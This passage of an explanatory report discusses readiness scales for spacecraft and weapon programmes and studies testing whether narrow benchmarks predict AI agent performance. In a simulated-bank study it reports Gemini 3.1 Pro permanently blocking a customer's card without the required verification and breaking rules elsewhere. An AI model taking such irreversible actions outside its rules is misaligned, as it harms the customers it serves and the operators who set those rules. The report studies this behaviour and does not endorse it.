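These cases show how assembly can go wrong, but not how often, because only failed missions lead to inquiries. If 95 of every 100 missions that skipped a full test succeeded, the inquiry reports would describe only the other five.

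Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. After a failure, investigators know which fault to look for and can usually name a test that would have revealed it. They would probably find missing tests in the records of a successful mission too. Ariane 5's engineers could not run every possible test, and they left the guidance units out of their simulation partly to make it more precise.

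A base rate requires a group of projects chosen before anyone knew the results. NASA's programme for carrying astronauts to the space station is a very small example. In 2014 NASA awarded contracts to two companies, Boeing and SpaceX. Smith (2026), in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028*, notes that SpaceX's capsule first carried astronauts in 2020 and was about to make its 13th operational flight in autumn 2026. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts ten years after the contract, compared with six for SpaceX, and has yet to make an operational flight. Two companies are too few to give a useful rate, but they show that studying only Starliner would be misleading.

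Ariane 5 flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023. Two launches failed completely and three failed partially, a total failure rate of 4%. Both complete failures were first flights, one of the original rocket and the other, in 2002, of a more powerful version. The rocket's second launch was one of the partial failures. A forecaster who applied the 4% rate to a first flight would therefore have been much too optimistic.

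Even this record doesn't isolate the risk of combining proven parts, because first flights also carry the risk of new parts. The 1996 failure came from old software on a new trajectory, whereas the 2002 failure began in the nozzle of a new engine.

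## Technology readiness levels in defence and space programmes

Studies of whole groups of programmes come closer to providing a base rate than inquiries into individual failures. NASA and the US Defense Department rate the maturity of new technologies on a nine-step scale called the *technology readiness level* (TRL). Researchers have compared programmes' ratings at the start with their later delays and costs.

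### The nine levels

NASA developed the technology readiness scale in the 1970s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, describes it as a way to assess the maturity of a technology and to compare maturity across different types of technology. The Defense Department began requiring it for new programmes in 2001.

| Level | What developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
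| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work |
| 4 | Tested a component or rough assembly in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a component or rough assembly in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of a system or subsystem in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system where it will operate |
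| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on missions |

*Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (GAO, 1999) illustrates technology readiness levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for the US Congress. At level 5 the radio's basic elements work together, but they are wired by hand on a sheet of plywood. At level 6 engineers have built a generic model and demonstrated it in a laboratory. At level 7 the radio has a case like the final one and works aboard a stand-in aircraft. Engineers don't install it in the intended cockpit and test it with the equipment it has to work with until level 8.

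Levels 4 and 5 describe a component capability, and the definitions mention a system only from level 6. NASA's list of common weaknesses in mission proposals includes rating only the components and treating the result as the system's rating without explaining why. Assembling parts at level 6 does not by itself bring the system to level 6. In reviews of these proposals, "system" means a single instrument or spacecraft subsystem, so every system on a spacecraft could be at level 6 before anyone had tested the complete craft.

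### Delays in 28 NASA programmes

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the maturity of 28 NASA programmes at their start with their schedule slippage, the extra time a programme took as a percentage of the original estimate. The last column of the table comes from a curve they fitted to the longest delay at each readiness level.

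| Level at start | Mean slippage | Longest slippage (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | about 210% |
| 5 | 57% | about 120% |
| 6 | 20% | about 70% |
| 7 | 19% | about 40% |
| 8 | 7% | about 20% |

At these averages, a programme planned to take five years would take almost nine if it started at level 4, and about five years and four months if it started at level 8. The average delay falls most between levels 5 and 6, where the definitions move from components to systems. The largest fall could be there by chance, because there are only about six programmes at each level and their delays vary widely.

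Dubos and colleagues summarise the averages with the formula

mean slippage = 8.29 × *e*^(−0.56 × TRL),

according to which each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation, but that is variation among the five averages, not among the 28 programmes. Individual programmes were much less predictable. At every level, at least one finished almost on time. This surprised Dubos and colleagues at levels 4 and 5, and they suspect that those programmes' planners had allowed a generous margin. Slippage depends on the plan as well as the work, so a cautious planner with immature technology may have none.

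The level assigned to each programme is an average, in which each component counts in proportion to its share of the cost:

programme level = *w*₁ × TRL₁ + *w*₂ × TRL₂ + …,

where *w* is a component's share. Dubos and colleagues then dropped the decimals, turning 4.62 into 4, because they thought the least mature components caused most of the delay. They considered using the lowest level of any component instead, but wanted to take each component's importance into account.

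Cost is a doubtful measure of importance. Suppose a programme spends 90% of its money on parts at level 8 and 10% on one part at level 3. Its average is 7.5, rounded down to 7, which corresponds to a delay of about 19% in the table. But if the spacecraft can't fly without the immature part, the whole programme has to wait for it. The average also leaves out the connections between parts. Ariane 5's guidance units had a long record of success on Ariane 4, so they would have raised such an average unless an assessor had marked them down for the new trajectory.

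Dubos and colleagues also calculated how much extra time planners should allow. They assumed that slippage at each level follows a bell curve, and estimated its standard deviation as a quarter of the range between the shortest and longest delays. On these assumptions, a programme starting at level 6 needs a margin of 43% to keep the risk of a further overrun to 20%, or 56% to keep it to 5%. Those margins are probably too small, because dividing the range by four suits a sample of about 30. With six programmes, the range averages only about 2.5 standard deviations, and correcting for that raises the margins to about 51% and 72%. A bell curve may also understate the worst delays, since a programme can finish very late but rarely very early.

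Edmund Conrow, an engineer who has written often on these scales, challenged the analysis. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), he re-examined the same 28 programmes to check the assertions about schedule risk, the shape of the distribution and the model. Conrow's *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (2011) raises a broader problem. The levels are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. An average treats one part at level 3 and another at level 7 as equivalent to two parts at level 5, but they may not be, because the step from 3 to 4 may take far less work than the step from 7 to 8.

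The sample also excludes programmes that NASA cancelled before they finished, because calculating slippage requires a final duration. Later studies add less confirmation than the same number of independent studies would. Bakke and Haskins (2018) note that many papers on readiness levels rely on a small number of US government programmes, and that several reuse NASA's data.

A readiness level shows only how mature a technology is now, but a forecaster predicting a date also needs to know how hard the next step will be. NASA's engineering handbook therefore pairs the level with a separate rating, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty. Forecasters can also use data on how long earlier technologies took to mature. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) simulates many possible schedules for US nuclear weapons programmes from historical readiness data. This produces a range of dates,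 but the method relies on the next technology maturing much as earlier ones did.

### Cost and delay in weapon programmes

GAO's 1999 study is smaller but gives ratings for individual technologies. GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies, from six companies and five weapon programmes, how mature each had been when it entered a product or programme. It could also report cost and delay for four of the products.

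| Product | Levels of its new technologies | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | none | none |

The pattern is striking, but four products are too few to separate the effect of maturity from that of their other differences. Both late products were weapons, while both on-time products were commercial. GAO had chosen the companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly. The managers rated maturity afterwards, and may well have remembered a technology as less mature because it had caused trouble. GAO itself warns that Comanche overran for many reasons, including changes to its scope and funding.

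A product can also appear to be on time because the slow work happened before its official start. Ford began pursuing voice-activated controls in 1983, when the technology was somewhere between readiness levels 3 and 5. It included the technology in the development of a new Jaguar in 1995, at level 8, and customers got it in the 1999 model. The table shows no delay because it starts from 1995, but going from early technology to finished product took about 16 years. Waiting for mature parts makes the remaining time easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time between the first demonstration and the finished product.

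Studies with larger samples link less mature technology to longer delays, but their findings on cost differ. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those with technologies at level 7 or higher when development began finished practically on time and on budget. The others finished 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%.

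*The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that technology maturity predicted schedule changes during development but not cost changes. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, predicted both.

Drawings may be the better predictor because they cover the complete product. An engineer can't finish drawing a bracket without knowing what it has to hold and where it attaches. A high share of finished drawings therefore suggests that the team has settled many of the connections between parts, which technology readiness levels don't measure. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't test it.

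The required level also seems to matter. GAO recommends level 7 at the start of development, while the Defense Department accepts level 6. Katz's dissertation found that following GAO's guidance on technology maturity made a difference to schedules, but found no evidence that following the department's guidance did. This is consistent with the idea that a prototype working in its real environment is more useful to a forecaster than one working in a simulated environment, though not finding an effect doesn't prove there is none. A programme may also gain little from the assessment itself. Olechowski and colleagues cite work by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or programme performance.

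### Prototypes of the whole system

Testing a prototype of the complete system is closer to an end-to-end test than rating its technologies is, so it ought to give a better forecast. *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Holzer and colleagues, 2015) compared 117 major US weapon programmes. It classified 70 as having demonstrated a system prototype before full development and 47 as not.

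The programmes with prototypes took an average of 9.1 years from their start to first service, compared with 11 years for the others. They had also finished more of their engineering drawings at the main design review, 74% against 51%. But the two groups had almost the same cost growth since the first full estimate, and they overran their planned time to service by almost the same percentage. Knowing that a programme had a prototype would therefore have done little to improve a forecast made by adding the usual percentage for delay to the official schedule.

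Copeland and colleagues report a benefit from prototypes over a shorter period. Between 2006 and 2011, costs grew by an average of 17.58% in programmes without prototypes and 7.82% in programmes with them. They call this a reduction of as much as 125%, but the reduction is 56%. They divided the difference by the smaller number, so 125% is how much higher cost growth was without prototypes.

The grouping is also less clear than it sounds, because Copeland and colleagues inferred many of the prototypes from the rules that applied to a programme. They counted programmes subject to a 2006 law as having demonstrated a system prototype, since the law required critical technologies to reach level 6 before development. But a model of a subsystem can satisfy level 6, so some of the 70 programmes may never have tested a prototype of the complete weapon.

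This way of counting also puts the newer programmes in the prototype group, and they have had less time to overrun. Average cost growth was 26.2% for programmes that began development before July 2001, when the department was adopting readiness levels, and 3.6% for those that began later. For those that began after the 2006 law took effect, it was 2.1%. Copeland and colleagues credit the policies with much of this fall. But the figures run only through 2011, so a programme that began development in 2008 had at most four years to go over budget. Programmes usually take seven years or more from the start of development to reach service.

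The shorter time to service has a similar problem. Copeland and colleagues sensibly left out projected dates, but as a result a recent programme enters the average only if it reached service quickly. Suppose half of all programmes take five years and half take eleven, whether or not they build a prototype, so the true average is eight years. Of the programmes that began in 2006, only the five-year ones would have reached service by 2012, so the measured average for that group would be five years.

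The official start date may also leave out some of the prototype work. Programmes build prototypes during the technology phase, which lasted an average of 3.2 years in a sample of 41 programmes. If the official start came before that phase, the prototype group's lead should be smaller when counted from the start of the programme than from the start of development. The lead was about 1.9 years by both measures, so some prototype work may have come before the official start, and counting it could remove the whole lead.

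Selection bias could make prototypes look more or less useful than they are. Before the law largely required prototypes, managers with more money or simpler weapons may have been more likely to build them, which would overstate the benefit. But the programmes with prototypes were also slightly more likely to carry six or more critical technologies into development, so they may have been the harder ones, and the comparison would then understate the benefit. A controlled experiment would settle the matter, but defence ministries are unlikely to assign prototypes to weapon programmes at random.

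### Rating the connections

A technology readiness level applies to a single technology. The *integration readiness level* (IRL) applies the same idea to the connection between two technologies. Its inventors started from a standard model of how computer networks communicate, so most of the levels concern the exchange of information. The table paraphrases the nine levels in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009).

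| Level | State of the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have identified the interface |
| 2 | The two technologies can influence each other through it |
| 3 | They can exchange data that both can interpret |
| 4 | They can check that the data received matches the data sent |
| 5 | They can establish, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | They can label, translate and structure information for its intended use |
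| 7 | Tests confirm that the connection meets its requirements, such as reliability |
| 8 | The connection works in a demonstration of the system in a relevant environment |
| 9 | The connection works on real missions |

Sauser and colleagues argue that many integration efforts never get past level 3, because engineers assume two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. Ariane 5's main computer received data from the guidance unit but processed a diagnostic message as flight data, which would count as a failure at level 6.

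The evidence needed for the lowest levels is simple. Sauser and colleagues surveyed 33 specialists, who gave most weight to a list of the technologies to connect, a description of what passes between them, and a diagram of the interfaces. DART's team might have struggled to provide that description, since most of its members didn't know that the navigation software used the GPS receiver's velocity reading.

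It is less certain whether the scale can predict problems. Its developers applied it to past projects, including Ariane 5 and the lost Mars Climate Orbiter, and found that it would have drawn attention to the immature connections, but they already knew what had gone wrong. A fair test would require rating the connections beforehand, in both successful and failed programmes, and comparing the ratings with the results. The statistical studies of delay and cost described above used technology levels, not integration levels.

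Rating connections in pairs also takes more work as systems grow, since ten parts have 45 possible pairs and 30 parts have 435, although most parts in a real system connect to only a few others. More seriously, some failures involve more than two parts. A robot's arm and computer may exchange data perfectly and still fail because they drain the battery they share. An assessor could add the battery as a part and rate its connections, but only after recognising that it mattered.

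Sauser and his colleagues also proposed a *system readiness level*, which combines the two scales into one number between 0 and 1. In outline, they divide every level by nine, multiply the technology levels by the levels of the connections, and average the results.

Multiplying readiness levels has no clear meaning, because the levels only show order and the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Suppose one part is at technology level 4 with a connection at level 9, and another part and its connection are both at level 6. Both products are 36, so the two appear equally ready. But the top level could just as well be numbered 12, on the grounds that succeeding on a real mission is an especially big step. The order of the levels would stay the same, but the first product would rise to 48, making the first part appear readier. If level 6 were instead numbered 6.5, the second product would rise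 to about 42, making the second part appear readier.

Averaging can also hide one immature connection. A system might have parts that are all at level 9, with ten essential connections between them. If nine of those connections are at level 9 and one is at level 1, their average is 0.91 on a scale where level 9 counts as 1, even though the system can't work.

Olechowski and colleagues report that Jimenez and Mavris object to the averaging and to treating the technology and integration scales as independent. The definitions support the second objection, because Sauser and colleagues write that reaching integration level 9 implies bringing the component to technology level 9. Jimenez and Mavris would drop the integration scale and write integration requirements into each technology level. That avoids the averaging, but it makes a single number cover more when people already interpret that number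 in different ways.

### How engineers use the scales

People who work with readiness levels also worry about integration. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems. Some concern how reviews are planned or how subjective the ratings are, while others concern system complexity, such as immature interfaces. An engineer at the power equipment company Alstom said a technology isn't ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", but the company hadn't found a way to include integration in its procedure.

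In *Technology readiness levels*, a later survey, Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners to choose the most and least important problems. Problems of system complexity ranked as the most critical, even though researchers had already proposed ways to deal with them. The survey shows what engineers worry about, not what delays projects, but it agrees with the finding that design maturity predicts more than technology maturity does.

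Tomaschek (2016) suggests that organisations use the scale for more than its original purpose of assessing maturity, which may be part of the difficulty. Once a programme's approval depends on its level, people have a reason to report a high one. James Thomsen, a defence consultant, made this point at a workshop that the US Army requested in April 2024, noting that money and careers depend on the decision. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, said decision makers should use the number to describe risk and not as a gate.

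The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) describes a workshop on whether integration levels could help the Army, which doesn't formally use them. Many participants liked having a common vocabulary, but several opposed requiring the levels because of the cost and delay. Hirshorn didn't think a formula combining the scales would be practical or useful. Jane Pinelis, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, thought a single formula could even be dangerous, because the right weights differ between missions.

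Two participants from industry gave rough figures for the cost of integration. Kory Matthews, a retired Boeing vice president, put it at 10–15% of a programme's total budget, and Michael Drews of Lockheed Martin put systems engineering, integration and testing at 25–30%. They may have been counting different things. By either figure, a developer who has paid only for the parts still has substantial work to fund. Ted Bowlds, a retired Air Force general, warned that programmes in trouble take money from other parts of the budget, and that taking it from integration raises the risk.

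NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes in words how far each technology has come, instead of assigning it a numbered readiness level. Allen Farrington, who works there, said the laboratory made the change because its staff had interpreted the levels in different ways. It later added tools and criteria to structure the descriptions. A forecaster loses nothing by this, since "worked for a week on a stand-in aircraft" is more informative than "level 7".

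### Readiness levels for AI

Both speakers in the workshop's session on artificial intelligence doubted that the existing integration scale would work for AI. Scott Fisher, who led integration for the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said the generic levels don't help at all and that separate versions for particular kinds of AI work would be better. Captain Xavier Lugo, who commanded a Defense Department task force on AI, said that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". He also thought it was hard to define when a system is good enough to move up a level.

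Technology readiness levels specify what developers have assembled and where they have tested it, but not how often it must succeed. OK-Robot, a household robot, completed 58.5% of its jobs in ten real homes. Because it is a prototype working where it is meant to operate, it arguably belongs at level 7, as would a robot that completed 99%. The lack of a required success rate matters more for an AI system that many people will try on jobs its developers never listed than for a rocket, whose builders have to meet detailed requirements before they can call it qualified.

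A rating also applies only to certain conditions. Waymo's cars have reached level 9 for driving passengers around the cities they serve, but the construction closures of 2026 show that they haven't reached it for freeways. An AI system's behaviour can vary this much between conditions that look similar to a person, so one level for the whole system would mislead.

Ratings can go out of date as well. Pinelis asked whether an integration level might change while a system is in use, since developers now update systems constantly. Brian Sauser, one of the scale's inventors, answered that the measurement has to be as dynamic as the environment. For an agent built on a language model, that could mean repeating the assessment whenever the developer changes the model. The new model may be better at every separate skill and still send the next program a request in the wrong format.

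Readiness levels make claims about AI somewhat more disciplined, because a developer who uses them must state whether a demonstration involved a component or a complete system, and whether it took place in a laboratory or in real use. The integration levels can also serve as a checklist for an agent's use of other software. An agent has reached level 3 if it sends a business program a request that the program can interpret. Level 4 requires a check that the right information arrived. The agent that misdated a bill in SaaS-Bench skipped this check.

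A project can use such a checklist without calculating a level. Fisher's team on Project Maven began with no concept of integration readiness levels and devised its own way to identify where parts of the system had to connect. It also set up infrastructure for testing the parts together and held events where government staff and contractors worked through integration problems. Pinelis noted that these events brought together people as well as technology, and that the formal scale has no level for bringing people together.

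## Whether narrow benchmarks predict agent benchmarks

Developers of language models usually test separate skills with *narrow benchmarks*, which are sets of self-contained questions. The model might have to solve a chemistry problem, write a short Python function, or write a paragraph that avoids a certain word. Its answer to one question doesn't affect the next.

In an *agent benchmark*, the model does a job using software called a *scaffold*, which gives it tools, records its work and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent gets a real program and a user's bug report, and has to find and fix the faulty code so that the program passes a set of tests. An agent benchmark is therefore closer to an end-to-end test than to a component test such as a narrow benchmark.

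Narrow benchmarks are much cheaper to run than agent benchmarks. At the prices listed in *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while asking it 500 questions from the knowledge test MMLU costs about $3. If scores on narrow benchmarks predicted scores on agent benchmarks, developers could skip most agent tests.

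### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

Song and colleagues tested 14 models on 19 narrow benchmarks and compared their scores with those on four agent benchmarks. Three of the agent benchmarks involve software: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose bug reports contain images) and SWT-Bench (in which agents write tests that expose a bug). The fourth, GAIA, consists of questions that an agent has to research on the web. For each agent benchmark, their method, PACE, picks 100 narrow questions from a pool of more than 44,000 and uses a model's answers to predict its score on that benchmark.

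To choose the questions, PACE needs a group of models that already have agent scores. It takes each narrow question in turn and calculates how closely the models' results on it follow their order on the agent benchmark. It picks some of the 100 questions on this relevance alone. It picks the rest by multiplying relevance by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the models' narrow results, which favours questions that reflect broad differences between models. In simplified form, the prediction is then

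predicted agent score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀,

where *x* is the model's score on a question and *w* is a weight fitted to the models with known agent scores.

PACE relies on existing agent scores, not an analysis of what the job requires, to choose among the 44,000 questions and weight them. Somebody therefore has to pay for a set of full agent tests first, and PACE saves money only on models evaluated after that.

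Searching so many questions with so few models also risks finding matches by luck. Suppose each question split 13 models at random into six that pass and seven that fail. The six that pass would be exactly the six best agents on one question in 1,716, so about 26 of the 44,000 questions would appear to predict the top six perfectly. Song and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn, choosing the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicting the missing model's score. Without this check, Lasso, a standard statistical method they used for comparison, would have looked more accurate than it was. Its predictions came within 0.5 points on average for the models used to fit it, but missed by 5.7 for new ones.

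The table shows how well PACE predicted the performance of unseen models. The last column is the share of model pairs it ranked correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
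| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Lasso's predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error, 2.8 points, but the lowest rank correlation with the real scores, 0.15. The models' real scores were probably close together, so almost any guess near the average would have been nearly right.

An error of 3.8 points therefore means little without a baseline, such as the error from always guessing the average, which Song and colleagues don't report. Lasso at the strictest setting they tried is a rough substitute. Its predictions contained no information about ranking and were off by 7.5 points on average across the four benchmarks, about twice PACE's error.

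### Picture puzzles that predict bug fixing

The questions PACE chose often look nothing like the tasks in the agent benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 questions were visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages, although the agent works only with text. Only seven tested writing code. For SWT-Bench, PACE chose 56 planning questions and 44 questions about images, and none that involved code.

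Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already do the direct code editing, so questions about it do little to show which models are better. A skill can be essential to a job and still be useless for ranking models if most of them have it.

Models may also differ mostly in a general ability that affects most tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that looked for common factors behind models' scores on many benchmarks. Ilić and a colleague found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. If a few factors explain most of the differences between models, many hard questions will help to rank the models, whatever subject the questions cover.

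PACE's success is therefore weak evidence that having the component skills is enough to complete a whole job. It shows that models with certain patterns of results on narrow benchmarks also tend to be good agents. Training a model on picture puzzles might raise its predicted score at fixing software without making it any better at that work. Song and colleagues warn that developers who know the chosen questions could exploit them this way, and suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping them private.

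### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker result in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. They studied 1,451 runs, about 97 for each of 15 models, in which agents dealt with customers of a simulated bank. The agents had to check customers' identities, get confirmations and follow the bank's rules.

Guo and colleagues defined seven broad skills, such as reasoning, using knowledge and picking out relevant information, rather than searching for questions that matched the results. They measured each skill with one or two existing benchmarks, then used each model's seven scores to predict its average success in the bank. To test the predictions, they left out all the models from one developer at a time, so that no model's success was predicted using data from that developer's other models.

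They also had an AI system read each run and grade seven behaviours, including planning, keeping track of what had changed, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time. The system wasn't told which model had produced the run or whether the bank's own grading counted it as a success. The table compares predictions of success on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Evidence used for the prediction | Rank correlation | Average error (points) |
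|---|---|---|
| Average success of the other developers' models | – | 8.5 |
| Seven narrow scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Seven behaviour scores | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Narrow and behaviour scores together | 0.78 | 4.6 |

Narrow scores reduced the error by 18% compared with guessing the average, but that figure is probably too high. Guo and colleagues used a statistical method with a penalty that limits reliance on any one score, and they set the penalty's strength after trying several values on the full set of models. When they chose the strength using only the models available for training, the error from narrow scores rose to 7.8 points, 8% lower than guessing. With the strength chosen this way, adding narrow scores to behaviour scores raised the error from 4.8 points to 6.1.

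The behaviour scores come from the same runs as the outcomes they appear to predict so well. A forecaster can't get them without running the agents on the job, and by then the results are known. A fairer test would be to grade behaviour on half of the tasks and predict success on the other half. The comparison still shows that the runs contain a lot of relevant information that the narrow scores miss.

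Narrow scores can be misleading. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven narrow skills, but lower on all seven behaviours. From the narrow scores, Guo and colleagues' method predicted an overall behaviour score of 68.5 for Gemini and 64.2 for Claude. The actual scores were 54.8 and 69.7.

### Recovering and knowing when to stop

Narrow scores predicted some behaviours better than others. Compared with guessing the average, they reduced the squared error by 44% for choosing the next action and 41% for planning, but only 18% for recovering from errors and 15% for knowing when to stop. These percentages use the favourable penalty. Under the stricter procedure, narrow scores predicted the overall behaviour score less accurately than guessing the average did, with an error of 8.0 points against 5.9, so the order of the behaviours is more trustworthy than the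 percentages.

Narrow benchmarks give a model little opportunity to recover from errors or judge whether a job is finished, the two least predictable behaviours. A model that answers a single question doesn't encounter the consequences of a mistake, and its task ends when it answers. Song and colleagues list only two of the 19 narrow benchmarks they used as testing error recovery, and PACE never picked more than three questions from those two for any agent benchmark.

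Recovery may also look unpredictable because it is hard to measure. The grader could score it only when an agent had made a mistake and had a chance to correct it. Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups and checked whether models that recovered better than predicted in one group also did so in the other. The correlation was 0.01. Much of the variation in recovery may therefore be noise or depend on the particular task. For stopping, the correlation was 0.65, which suggests that models differ consistently in when they stop, in ways that narrow scores don't capture.

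One narrow skill, following precise instructions about the form of an answer, was negatively correlated with recovery (−0.75). Claude models account for part of this, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the two best recovery scores and the two worst scores on this skill. Without Anthropic's models, the correlation was −0.42.

Agents that reach different points in a job face different difficulties, which could make one look worse than another. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues started three models from identical points in earlier runs, with the same history, tools and customer. In one case, a customer had reported a stolen card. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three attempts, and in three more when it was also instructed to check the requirements first. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 did not make this mistake. The models still differed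 across 18 such starting points, with Gemini breaking a rule at least once in six, GLM in three and Claude in one. Three models are too few to support a general conclusion, and the researchers had already inspected some of the starting points.

### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about whether narrow benchmarks are useful, but they asked different questions of different data.

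| | PACE | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow evidence | 100 questions chosen to match each agent benchmark | Seven broad skill scores defined in advance |
| Job | Software work and web research | Customer service in a bank |
| Models left out of each test | One | All from one developer |
| Rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Average error | 3.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Error of an uninformed guess | Roughly 7.5 points | 8.5 points |

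PACE could discard any question that didn't help predict agent scores. An average over thousands of questions includes many that every good model passes and others that depend on obscure facts, and these dilute the informative ones. Discarding them gives PACE a legitimate advantage when agent scores are available to guide the selection. A forecaster with access only to published benchmark averages is in the same position as Guo and colleagues.

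The way each study held out models for testing may matter just as much. Of the 14 models in PACE, 11 had at least one relative from the same developer. To predict the score of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, PACE could use results from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably share much of its training. PACE's figures therefore measure how well it predicts the score of a new version of a familiar model, while the banking figures measure predictions for a model from a developer whose agents nobody has tested. The second prediction is harder, and buyers need it when a new company enters the market.

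The jobs also differ. Much of the banking task is following rules and dealing with a customer, which few narrow benchmarks resemble. But the type of job can't be the whole explanation, because the questions PACE chose for software work didn't resemble that work either. All the PACE results also come from one scaffold, OpenHands, and a different one might help some models more than others and change their ranking.

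When models' scores are more spread out, the models are easier to rank, but prediction errors in points are larger. That probably matters for SWE-bench Verified, where the scores were close together, but it can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' averages, because uninformed guesses were wrong by similar amounts in both studies. Retesting PACE while leaving out all of one developer's models at a time would show how much of its success depends on data from other models by the same developer. Neither study reports such a test.

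### Ranking, level and date

PACE ranks models well enough to screen candidates. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so 84% accuracy means about 14 pairs are in the wrong order, and most of those probably have similar scores. A developer could use PACE to drop weak versions of a model before paying for full tests, a use Song and colleagues propose. It is less suitable for choosing between the two best models. A ranking based on seven general skill scores would be unreliable throughout when the developer is unfamiliar, as the results for Gemini and Claude Sonnet show.

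Both studies predict a model's average score across a benchmark's tasks. A buyer who learns that a model will probably solve 70% of the tasks, give or take 4 points, still doesn't know whether it will do the jobs they have in mind. Accurate prediction also depends on the new model resembling those used to fit the weights. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a different design or a new kind of training, and recommend refreshing the set regularly.

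Neither study predicts a date, because each needs the narrow benchmark results of a model that already exists. PACE also gives the same predicted score to any two models that pass all 100 questions, even if one is much better. Forecasting a date would require a further step, such as the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues describe. These laws estimate a few underlying abilities from benchmark scores and relate them to the amount of computing used in training. A forecaster who knew how fast that amount would grow could use the relationship to predict dates, but would have to assume that it will hold for future models.

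### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou and colleagues also developed a way to predict success on individual questions. In their main study, they had the language model GPT-4o rate the demands of more than 16,000 benchmark questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time.

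The study compares abilities with demands separately on each scale. In a simplified example from its 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. Averaging would hide this shortfall, as it can with technology readiness levels, because the model's average ability of 2.25 is well above the average demand of 1.25.

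Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models, including OpenAI's o1, the most accurate. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, and the program scored 84% on kinds of question it had seen, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

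The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skill it measures. GSM8K and OlymMATH both supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but one small reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek's R1, solved 90.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.3% of the problems in the hard version of OlymMATH. A developer who used the GSM8K score to demonstrate "mathematical reasoning" would have given almost no indication of how the model would do on OlymMATH.

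It is unclear how well the method would work for agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to events. Predictions for new benchmarks also worsened most for models trained to reason before answering, the type most agents now use.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a question made of ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than one sum but requires no more skill at arithmetic. They regard this as a distortion, because it makes the model look worse at arithmetic than it is, so they measure the amount of material on a separate scale. That makes sense for measuring arithmetic, but an agent that has to enter ten figures in a tax return must get all ten right, so a forecast of whether it can do the whole job has to account for accumulated errors.

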